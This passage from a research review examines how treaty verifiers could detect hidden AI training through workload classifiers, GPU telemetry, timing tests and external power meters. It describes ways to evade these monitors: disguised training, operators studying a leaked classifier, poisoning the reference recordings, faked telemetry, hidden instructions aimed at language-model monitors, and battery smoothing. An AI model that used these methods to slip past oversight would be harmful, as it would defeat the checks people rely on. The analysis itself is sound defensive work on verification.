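Testability matters more, because two rival governments could run the same frozen classifier on thousands of labelled jobs, count its mistakes and check that the installed copy is identical. They couldn't test Goertzel's Nanny this way, because its hardest test would come only once it had real power. Scher and Thiergart point out that even temporary access to an operator's code would help, since it would supply correctly labelled examples from that operator's machines. But someone still has to do the testing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study as of April 2026 gave false-alarm rates for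 detecting training from power use.

A narrow monitor can also work with very little secret information. Drexler observes that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. He was writing about AI systems working together, but the point also applies to a treaty monitor. A classifier that receives only power and temperature readings can't leak source code, though the readings themselves may reveal some secrets.

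Finally, a classifier has no goals beyond its task. It calculates a label and stops, and nothing in that job would lead it to resist being switched off. Its errors can be serious, but people can correct the program and reinstall it. The people who run a surveillance system may have goals of their own, which a narrow design does not change.

The limited access and the testing are probably the most valuable features for an agreement between rivals, because each side can check them without trusting the other's intentions.

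### What they miss

A classifier checks only for what its developers built it to detect. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A classifier might find that the readings fit a weather simulation and raise no alarm, whereas a person would wonder why an AI company was suddenly so interested in the weather.

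The monitor also receives no data from chips it does not cover. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the design of data centres, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do for nuclear facilities, to make sure that they contain no hidden rooms of undeclared machines. Splitting a run among several cloud providers creates a similar gap. Each provider then has only part of the evidence, which makes classification less accurate.

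New training methods are another problem, because a classifier that learned from last year's training runs may not recognise next year's. The verifier can reduce this risk by having the monitor approve only the kinds of work it recognises as permitted and flag everything else. Unfamiliar training would then trigger an alarm, but so would unfamiliar permitted work, and these false alarms could be frequent because AI companies constantly change their software.

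A capable operator can also study the monitor. If the operator has a copy, which fair testing may require, it can try one disguise after another in private. If each disguise independently has a 1% chance of passing, 300 attempts give the operator a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, which it can then use for the real run. Scher and Thiergart expect many ways of classifying work to be hard to secure against a well-resourced state. The verifier can search for disguises first, much as Drexler's competing design teams would, and keep the final version of the monitor secret. Secrecy makes the monitor harder to study, but the operator then has to accept accusations from a program it can't examine.

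The blogger dynomight raises a related objection to AI guardians in *The second system problem*. If the measures that make a guardian safe also make it slower or less intelligent, it will lose to an AI that somebody builds without them. A compute monitor is less vulnerable to this objection because it only has to detect the training run in time for people to stop it, not defeat a superior AI. But an operator that already has a very capable AI could use it to work out how to disguise the run, so the verifier can't expect a monitor built today to remain adequate.

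Using several monitors helps if they fail in different ways. Three independent monitors that each miss 20% of violations would together miss only 0.8%, though if each wrongly flags 1% of permitted jobs, the combined false-alarm rate rises to about 3%. If all three learned from the same examples, they may miss the same violations, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 20%. With small classifiers, such shared errors are a more realistic worry than the deliberate collusion Drexler discusses.

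People still have to decide which of the monitors' flags justify a request to see confidential code, and whether the operator's explanation is believable. In the earlier example with 10,000 jobs, only about one flag in twelve was correct. Goertzel expected people to become less and less capable of this kind of oversight. Narrow monitors reduce how much people have to examine, but the cases that reach them are the hardest.

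### When the monitor is a language model

A language model could take over some of that judgement. It could read a job's source code, or logs of what the computers have run, and look for steps that change a model's parameters. It might also detect that a supposed weather simulation contains no equations for air pressure or temperature, which a classifier that works from a dozen readings cannot do.

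The model needs access to the code operators most want to protect. It also reads text the operator wrote, which might include misleading comments or hidden instructions to the model. Even if the model reads the code correctly and reports on it honestly, the verifier learns only what the code would do and still has to establish that the chips ran it.

A language model is also harder to test. The classifier takes a short list of numbers, so its developers can try a good sample of the realistic combinations. A language model accepts any text, so a good score on thousands of programs is weaker evidence that it will judge the next one correctly, particularly if an opponent wrote it.

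Whether such a model counts as narrow depends on whether the word refers to its job or its abilities. A model that receives fixed files, chooses one of three labels and keeps no memory has a bounded job and would qualify as a service under Drexler's definition. But its abilities are broad, since the same model could write a poem or a computer virus if someone gave it a different instruction. Once it can choose which files to open, search the operator's network or remember earlier inspections, it is conducting an open-ended investigation. If it can also shut down machines, it has a small share of the Nanny's powers. Calling such a system narrow is misleading, and the arguments about testability and limited access no longer support using it.

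Scher and Thiergart see promise in an AI system that both sides trust, because it could examine sensitive material and reveal only the agreed answer. They add that this depends on favourable developments in AI technology.

A verifier could also combine the two kinds of monitor, with a small classifier screening every job and a language model reading the code of flagged jobs. In the example of 10,000 jobs, the model would read the code for only about 109, which protects most of the operator's secrets. But the classifier missed one of the ten violations, so the model would never read that job's code. Reading a random 1% of the unflagged jobs would add only a 1% chance of finding it.

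## Can a chip's own readings reveal hidden training?

The error rates in those examples were invented, but Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured real ones in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They built a workload classifier that uses only telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, and then tried over five rounds to get disguised training past it. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to restrict AI training. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), such an agreement would still allow people to run physics simulations, render graphics and use finished models, so a developer could evade it by disguising training as one of these.

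### What training does to a chip

Running a finished model, called inference, consists only of forward passes, in which the chip puts the input through the model's layers to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and an update, in which it changes the parameters to reduce that error.

The usual estimate for a model with *N* parameters is 2*N* operations per token (a word or part of a word) for the forward pass and 4*N* for the backward pass. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations to process a token in inference and 420 billion to train on it.

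These steps also draw power differently. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, the forward pass in training is a short burst of high power, and the backward pass is a longer stretch with more variation. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's arithmetic units are fairly idle. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a sensor outside the chip and found that the update was the clearest sign of training. Inference draws high power while the chip processes a prompt and lower power while it writes the answer one token at a time.

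Large training runs also make the power use of many chips rise and fall together, because the chips have to exchange results before they can continue. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (2025) shows this for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight machines, where power dropped on all of them at regular intervals.

Rahman and Tajdari regard energy use as the hardest of these signs to remove. An operator can shift its energy use around or train less, but training on a token will still take more energy than running inference on it. But the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed, so the same energy could have gone into training on a million tokens or running inference on three million. Energy use would be much stronger evidence if the verifier could independently check how much inference the chip had done.

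### From readings to an alarm

The classifier starts with nine readings, taken once a second. They cover how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and how much data the chip sends to and receives from the rest of the computer. Nvidia's management software already provides these readings, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. None of them contains the model's parameters or its training data.

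The program then cuts the stream of readings into windows. In the main tests, each window lasted 30 seconds and overlapped the next by 15 seconds. Each window holds 270 numbers.

From each window the program calculates 166 features. Most are ordinary statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings, such as the average, the maximum and the spread. Others describe patterns over time. Autocorrelation, for example, measures how closely a signal resembles itself *k* seconds later:

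*r*ₖ = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ₜ is the reading at second *t* and *x̄* is the average over the window. *r*₁₀ is high if power rises and falls every ten seconds, and close to zero for random noise. One reading a second is too slow to follow a training step that lasts half a second, so for fast training the classifier depends on averages and slower changes, such as memory filling up at the start of a run.

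A random forest turns the features into a probability. It consists of decision trees, each a branching series of yes/no tests, such as "is the spread in power above 40 watts?", that ends in a label. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the labelled windows, and each test uses a feature picked from a small random subset, so the trees make somewhat different mistakes. If about 300 of the 400 trees end in "training", the estimated probability of training is about 75%.

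Finally, the verifier sets the cut-off for an alarm, as with the simpler classifier described earlier. A regulator looking for secret training might choose a low cut-off, while a cloud company would probably choose a higher one to avoid accusing its customers, and neither has to retrain the classifier.

This complexity does seem necessary. A weighted sum of the same features reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for the forest. A rule based on a single number did much worse. Rahman and Tajdari tried the ratio of arithmetic to data moved from memory, an obvious candidate because training does a lot of arithmetic. Of 286 set-ups that weren't training, 101 had ratios in the range typical of training.

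For actual use, they split the decision between two forests. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. The second uses patterns in power and memory rather than their absolute levels, so it depends less on the particular chip or model.

### The measured error rates

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-centre processor. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs averaged about five minutes of GPU time.

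The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Longer windows made little difference, since five-second windows gave 98.15% accuracy.

The false-alarm rate is probably the less reliable of the two error rates, because it depends on which permitted programs the researchers included. They used 40 kinds of inference and fewer than 20 kinds of non-AI work. They acknowledge leaving out data processing, predictive analytics, and inference for many users at once, which large AI companies run on their chips for much of the day.

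Another limitation is that nobody has tested the classifier on a large training run. The largest experiments used eight GPUs in one machine, whereas a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because their chips have to communicate so much, which seems reasonable.

Their list of training runs also doesn't mention reinforcement learning, which includes a lot of inference. If a chip only generates the attempts that a model learns from, a classifier would correctly label its work as inference, but the verifier would still want to count that work towards the size of the training run.

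### Disguised training

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. They estimated how well the classifier would work on a new kind of disguise by training it on all but one family and testing it on the one left out.

| Round | Detection before retraining | Detection of an unseen family after retraining |
|---|---|---|
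| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, operator knows the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. On unseen disguises, it averaged 95.2% across the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% when the two families from the fifth round are included. Gargiulo and Kulp quote the study's average for unseen disguises as 98.2%, but that figure is the accuracy across all the runs.

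An average over disguises overstates how well the classifier would work against a real operator, who can choose the most effective disguise. The classifier's weakest result in the first four rounds was 59%. In the fifth round, the researchers acted as an operator who had obtained the classifier and designed disguises to evade it. Some of these disguises escaped the previous classifier up to 94% of the time. Even after retraining on the other disguises, the classifier detected the hardest unseen family only 43% of the time.

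Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a "disaster scenario" in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. A forum post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that a treaty between rival states should normally assume the developer has access to the classifier, because both sides would have to be able to inspect it. This is a good objection. For a classifier the operator can inspect, the relevant detection rates are 43% to 87%, measured against only two families of disguise.

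The results for several GPUs are more encouraging. Detection of unseen disguises was at least 99.6%, apparently because communication between the chips provides extra signs of training. Large runs need many chips, so these experiments are closer to the case that matters. But the fifth round, in which the operator knew the classifier, didn't include a separate test on several GPUs.

Disguises also slow training. Rahman and Tajdari expect this to make them uneconomic for the largest models, but leave measuring the slowdown needed to beat an open classifier to future work. A disguise that halved training speed would turn a 100-day run into a 200-day run, or require twice as many chips. This might deter a company in a close race, but the forum post points out that it wouldn't deter someone with non-economic motives, who can pay and wait. Some disguises also made the rest of the computer work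 harder. On one desktop machine, they raised power use outside the GPU to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter at the wall would detect this difference, which the chip's own readings miss.

### New chips and new programs

A verifier will often meet a GPU model that its classifier wasn't trained on. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine GPU models in turn, training the classifier on the other eight and testing it on the one left out, using undisguised work. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and at least 99.4% for the other, the B200. Training on a variety of GPUs was essential, as classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than guessing.

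The near-perfect scores are probably due in part to familiar programs, since the classifier could have trained on the same program running on another GPU. When the researchers left one undisguised program at a time out of the training data, average accuracy was 97.6%. All nine GPUs were recent Nvidia products. Google's TPUs and chips made by AMD, Amazon and Huawei provide different readings, so the classifier would need new examples from each.

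*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a different approach, in which a program learns only what training looks like and measures how far other work is from that pattern. On a single GPU, a program that had learned only from the training of Llama language models also recognised the training of Qwen models, which come from another developer. Inference was much further from the pattern, but so was the training of an image-recognition network. The training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The method may therefore generalise well across today's language models but miss training that works differently.

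### When the operator controls the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. This is realistic when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer doesn't control the software that reads the chip. It is much less realistic when a government monitors a company that owns its chips, because the company could send false readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Even a perfect classifier would then give the wrong answer. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to such a company only if hardware protections prevent it from faking readings. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the necessary protections don't yet exist.

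In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chip's software or its host computer. Their verifier sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late.

The tests used three kinds of calculation: a search that thousands of parallel processes can share, a long sequence of steps that must run in order, and the multiplication of very large matrices. Language models running on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But a constant stream of problems used extra power and memory, and some tests noticeably slowed the language models.

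A fourth test checks the GPU's memory and is much less disruptive. The verifier fills part of the memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the experiments on an H100, and at unpredictable moments asks for a calculation that needs all of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, fetching it delays the answer. The delay was more than 350 milliseconds, large enough to detect over a network. The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed models that fitted in the remaining memory. Still, giving up 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes is a major sacrifice for an operator with legitimate work to do.

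These tests detect whether a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but they can't distinguish training from inference. They would therefore be most useful for chips that an operator has declared idle. They couldn't have confirmed OpenAI's September pause at sites where the chips were still serving ChatGPT. Monfared and colleagues haven't set thresholds or measured error rates, so it isn't yet known how often the tests would wrongly flag an idle chip.

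### More detailed readings

Nvidia's tools for programmers can record far more than the nine basic readings. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this detail to check claims about a model's size during inference. Its code, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, looks for a model size that fits the measurements but contradicts the claim. In the tests, the claimed limits were 25% above or below the true size. A customer could use such a check to confirm that a cloud company was running the large model it had paid for, and a regulator could use it to enforce a maximum size.

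Rahman and Tajdari report that collecting the extra detail adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, so the job takes 13 to 54 times as long. The tool is meant for debugging, not continuous use. They report accuracy of 87–93% for WAVE, but on a different problem, distinguishing kinds of inference, so this doesn't show that the lower-overhead readings are better. The slowdown rules out continuous monitoring, although taking a short sample from a suspicious job might be practical.

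### Why most alarms would be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, 97.4% of the alarms were correct. This was possible because more than 60% of the runs were training. Hidden training in a real data centre would presumably be rare, and the same classifier would then raise mostly false alarms. If π is the share of jobs that are hidden training, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

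π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 of 10,000 jobs are hidden training. With *d* = 0.989 and *f* = 0.0306, about 3.1% of alarms would be real. The verifier would receive about 10 correct alarms and 306 false ones. Against the hardest disguise, it would catch only 4 of the 10 hidden runs, and the share of alarms that are real would fall to 1.4%. For half of all alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of the rate the researchers measured.

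The measured rates apply to 30-second windows, but this calculation applies them to whole jobs. A site with 50,000 GPUs produces 144 million windows a day, and 3.06% of those is more than 4 million. Nobody could investigate that many individually, so the verifier has to combine many windows before accusing anyone.

The verifier can reduce false alarms by taking three windows from different times in each job and raising an alarm only if the classifier flags all three. If the classifier's errors on the three windows are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.003%, detection falls only to 96.7%, and 97% of alarms are real.

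Some permitted programs probably resemble training whenever they run. If 1% of permitted jobs trigger the classifier in every window and the other false alarms are random, only about 9% of alarms are real after three windows. More windows hardly help, because the jobs causing the remaining false alarms trigger the classifier every time. Rahman and Tajdari's overall rate doesn't show how many programs behave like this, and that number may matter more for a treaty than the rate itself.

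The verifier can also concentrate on the largest jobs. A flagged job on eight GPUs is irrelevant to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP unless it is part of a much larger job. If a site runs 50 very large jobs in a year and one is hidden training, about 40% of alarms are real even if the verifier observes each job only once. The verifier needs to know which chips are working together to do this, and it can't simply accept the operator's list of jobs.

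A second test can rule out many of the remaining false alarms. The verifier applies it only to the 316 jobs that the classifier flagged, so it can be slow or expensive. If it detects 90% of hidden training and wrongly flags 1% of permitted jobs, about 9 hidden runs and 3 permitted jobs would fail both tests. Roughly three-quarters of the final accusations would then be correct, but overall detection would fall from 98.9% to 89%.

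The 1% in this example has to hold for permitted jobs that the classifier has already mistaken for training, and these may be harder for the second test too. If the second test wrongly flags 10% of them, about 31 permitted jobs fail both tests and fewer than a quarter of the accusations are correct. Developers of a second test should therefore measure its errors on the permitted jobs that the classifier wrongly flags.

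## Can outside power sensors reveal hidden training?

A verifier with its own sensor doesn't have to trust readings from the operator's chips. To make a probe around a power cable give misleading readings, the operator has to change the computation itself, which usually makes training slower or less efficient.

The obvious external sensor is a meter on the power feed. In their study of how much hidden computing a power reading can rule out, Kimpson and colleagues also mention antennas, microphones and thermal cameras. Inspectors could add these sensors to existing data centres. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested power measurements, two on a single GPU and one at the level of a whole building.

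A verifier who relies on an outside power probe gets less information but can trust it more. The probe supplies only one kind of reading, though it can take millions of measurements a second, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine kinds. Gargiulo and Kulp add that a probe requires physical access to the machines, protection against tampering and probably a permanent presence on site.

### A probe on one GPU

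Gargiulo and Kulp monitored the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses the magnetic field around a cable. The coil responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure total energy. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and matrix multiplication.

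Their classifier is a two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses 30 features, 22 of which describe how the signal divides between slow and fast changes. None depends on the absolute size of the current. On language models not in its training data, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Labelling every recording as training would have scored 55%.

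The very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256. A much cheaper instrument might therefore work nearly as well.

They then made 680 recordings of four disguises meant to make training look like inference. Like Rahman and Tajdari, they left each disguise out of the classifier's training data in turn. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, the 95% interval for the detection rate was 48–88%. That disguise confined the parameter update, the clearest sign of training, to about 1% of the recording, so features calculated over the full five seconds barely changed.

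The researchers added a rule that looks for the update directly. The current dips briefly while it happens, and they measured the depth of the dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median of the recording)

The depth is close to 0 during the steady parts of a computation and was typically about 0.68 under the hardest disguise. The rule relabels a recording from inference to training if the depth exceeds a cut-off (between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the version of the classifier) and the signal in the dip is mostly slow. The second condition excludes moments when the chip is idle. With this rule, detection of the hardest disguise rose to 98–100%.

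This is a real improvement, but the researchers designed the rule for a disguise they already knew, so the 98% isn't a good estimate for a new disguise. The rule may also produce more false alarms. The researchers chose the cut-off so that none of their permitted recordings would trigger it. On recordings they hadn't used to choose it, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs with 10 hidden training runs, an extra 2.5 points would mean about 250 more false alarms.

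The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run that normally takes 100 days would take 139 to 326 days. The hardest disguise also allows changes to only a small share of a model's parameters, which makes it better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one. The slowdown may be smaller for bigger models, since three of the four disguises slowed a 21-billion-parameter model less than a 4-billion-parameter one, though the two models also differ in design.

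A more immediate problem is that the inference recordings cover only the reading of prompts, while a real chatbot also writes answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt the classifier from the published recordings and tested it on his own recordings of a different model. The version trained on disguises labelled all the permitted prompt-reading as training. The version trained without them made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed one of three hidden runs. Kimpson's copy was less accurate than the original even on the original data (91% versus 97%), so this isn't an exact test. Still, a verifier could not have known in advance which error to expect.

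### Learning only the permitted work

Kimpson's main experiment needs no examples of training. The verifier records the work the operator has declared, and a program later flags anything that doesn't resemble those recordings. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this approach, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried it with sensors outside the chip. The approach should be harder to evade than an ordinary classifier, which might accept anything that doesn't look like training. Here the operator has to make training look like the particular work it declared.

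Kimpson used the same kind of GPU and probe as Gargiulo and Kulp and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted activities were reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. He divided the recordings into five-second windows, calculated 25 features for each, and gave the permitted windows to an isolation forest, a program that measures how unusual a piece of data is.

Each tree in the forest picks a feature at random, splits the windows at a random value, and repeats this to separate them from each other. An unusual window tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a typical one has many close neighbours and takes longer to separate. The score is

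*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and *c* is the average for a data set of that size. A score of 0.5 is ordinary, and a score near 1 is very unusual.

Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the cut-off at 0.629, the score that 5% of the windows in those recordings exceeded. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the cut-off, so a single odd window does not trigger it.

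The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise that had not been in its data. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes among permitted inference. The monitor caught all 188 that he scored. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

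The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Only 28 minutes were inference, all of it generating answers. No false alarms occurred during inference, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would produce about 5,700 an hour at a site with 50,000 GPUs. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run needs thousands of GPUs. Kimpson tested only one chip, so it is unknown whether false alarms would also occur on many chips at once.

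An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may have nothing to do with AI. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions but doesn't itself prove a violation. The approach therefore seems best for a site with a short, stable list of permitted work. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to declare much more, and inspectors would have to record all of it.

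Kimpson also trained an ordinary classifier on his recordings, including examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes too, but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of inference. Learning only permitted work is therefore useful more because nobody has to predict what a violation will look like than because it improves detection.

### When the recordings of permitted work are wrong

Whether outside power sensors can reveal hidden training depends on the reference, Kimpson's term for the recordings of permitted work. Inspectors have to make these recordings on the operator's own chips, which gives the operator a chance to interfere.

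Some mistakes make the monitor unusable but are easy to notice. If inspectors leave a permitted activity out of the reference altogether, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does it. When idling and prompt-reading were left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

Detection suffers much more if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording. Kimpson's cut-off came from 340 permitted windows, of which 5%, or 17, scored above it. He then added 18 windows of training, which scored high enough to take over the top 5% and push the cut-off into the range of scores that training produces. Detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. The higher cut-off also reduced false alarms, so inspectors might have thought the monitor had improved.

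The forest learns what is normal from the other part of the reference, and training in that part also hides violations. When training made up 7% of the windows in that part, the monitor flagged none of a separate run of ordinary training.

An honest mistake can have the same result. In one test, Kimpson included idling in the recordings used to set the cut-off but not in those used to train the forest. Idling then looked very unusual, which raised the cut-off from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work.

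Inspectors can check for this by running some known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The monitor with the idling mistake flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, compared with 100% for the working one. But ordinary training is an easy test. When the reference included 18 windows of secret training, the monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run. The check therefore has to include training that resembles permitted work as closely as a real violation might. To design it, inspectors have to predict some of the possible disguises, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

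Kimpson also recommends that inspectors closely watch the reference being recorded and repeat the recording on different days. In a rough check, comparison with a reference recorded in about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

The experiment is a promising start, but it involved one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The disguises weren't tailored to this monitor, and they didn't include the one that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. An operator who could adjust a disguise to suit the monitor might need only a small improvement to evade it, since the best-hidden run's lowest score was 0.658, just above the cut-off of 0.629.

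### A meter for the whole building

Putting a probe on every GPU would be a large job, and many operators would refuse. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead considers a meter on the power supply to a rack or building. That meter can't detect the brief dip from an update on one chip, but it can detect the shared rise and fall in power during a large training run, which repeats about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm like this because requests start and finish at different times.

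These swings are large enough to worry grid operators. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards. NERC says a large data centre's demand may fall by 300 MW within moments when one phase of training ends, and rise again as suddenly.

The rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating GPU or a congested network changes the length of each cycle. This makes a simple test for a fixed frequency less reliable. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a test detected 98% of runs when the rhythm didn't drift, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

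Their detector follows the rhythm as it changes:

1. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame it measures the strength of 23 possible rhythms, from roughly 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the median for that frame.
3. It chooses one rhythm per frame so that the total strength is as high as possible, with a penalty for every change between neighbouring frames.

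The final score is

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [Σ *L* − λ Σ |change|]

where *N* is the number of frames, *L* is the logarithm of the chosen rhythm's relative strength, and each change counts in steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second. The researchers set λ, the size of the penalty, to 1. There are about 10^49 possible sequences of rhythms, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Researchers use the same technique in sonar and in the search for gravitational waves.

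Noise can be strong at one rhythm in one frame and at a very different rhythm in the next, but the penalties for following such a jump are too large. One simulated inference trace, for example, scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for a 1% false-alarm rate.

The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a single five-minute window, and all of them when the drift was 0.4 cycles per second or less. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging power over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32% because the high and low phases largely cancel out.

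### The cost of hiding the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector found at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. Only one kind hid a large share of the five-minute windows, by making the rhythm too irregular for the detector to track. In its strongest form, it hid 73% of them.

This disguise made the model learn less from the same amount of compute, though it didn't slow the chips. In tests on a model with 30 million parameters, the strongest form meant the model needed 93% more compute to reach the same error. With another form, which hid 55% of windows, it needed 267% more. At those rates, a run that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would need between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^26. The lower figure may fall with practice, since adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise reduced the extra compute from 93% to 81%. Nobody knows whether a frontier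 model would need a similar increase.

A real run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the researchers also combined the windows over a day. For each new window, the verifier finds the fraction *p* of permitted windows that score at least as high, and multiplies a running total by 1/(2√*p*). A window in the top 1% multiplies the total by at least 5, while a typical window multiplies it by about 0.7. An alarm sounds if the total passes 1,000.

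For a site that does only permitted work, the average factor is 1. If the windows are independent, the chance that the total ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. If the verifier repeated a daily check instead, the risk of a false accusation would keep growing.

Over 24 simulated hours, the test caught 87% of 200 runs that used the strongest disguise, half of them within about an hour. Within six hours, it caught every run that used the other form. Watching longer would help little with the remaining 13%, because the total didn't grow on average in 25 of the 200 runs, and this test would probably never have caught those.

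### Simulated data and other rhythms

All of these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The model of training comes from Ko and Zhu's (2025) study of grid stability, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. They based it on published measurements but couldn't test it properly against whole data centres, because companies keep their power data private. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real measurements. If real inference is more rhythmic than their model, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

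Public data only partly fill this gap. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power readings from H100s during training, fine-tuning and inference. The readings were taken ten times a second, which is fast enough for the detector. But they are from individual machines, and the researchers used a model to scale them up to a building.

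Some real training may also cycle too slowly for the detector to find. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) describes GPU measurements in which the main training cycle took about 20 seconds, or 0.05 cycles per second, while the detector's search begins at 0.3 cycles per second. A verifier could extend the search to slower cycles, but would need longer frames.

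The detector also responds to rhythms unrelated to training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches up and down. Three more elaborate classifiers each labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. A better algorithm can't distinguish two activities that produce the same power readings.

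The researchers found such a rhythm on a real Nvidia A100, where the chip's own power management produced an oscillation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second. A verifier could list the known rhythms at each site and discount them, but an operator who knew the list could try to hide training among them.

A site might be allowed to adapt existing models or train new ones below the threshold, and the detector would find those runs too. Its results are therefore much clearer at a site that has declared only inference.

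### Batteries and grid rules

An operator could also flatten the rhythm with energy storage that supplies power during busy phases and recharges during quiet ones. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate this. The storage wouldn't slow training, and the operator might have a legitimate reason to install it.

*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes an energy storage unit that slows the changes in power that reach the grid. It works with any training job without changes to the software. The prototype handles 10 kilowatts, and its parts cost $3,500. At about one kilowatt per H100, that is $350 per GPU, a small fraction of the chip's price. The unit limits how quickly power changes but may not remove every trace of the training rhythm.

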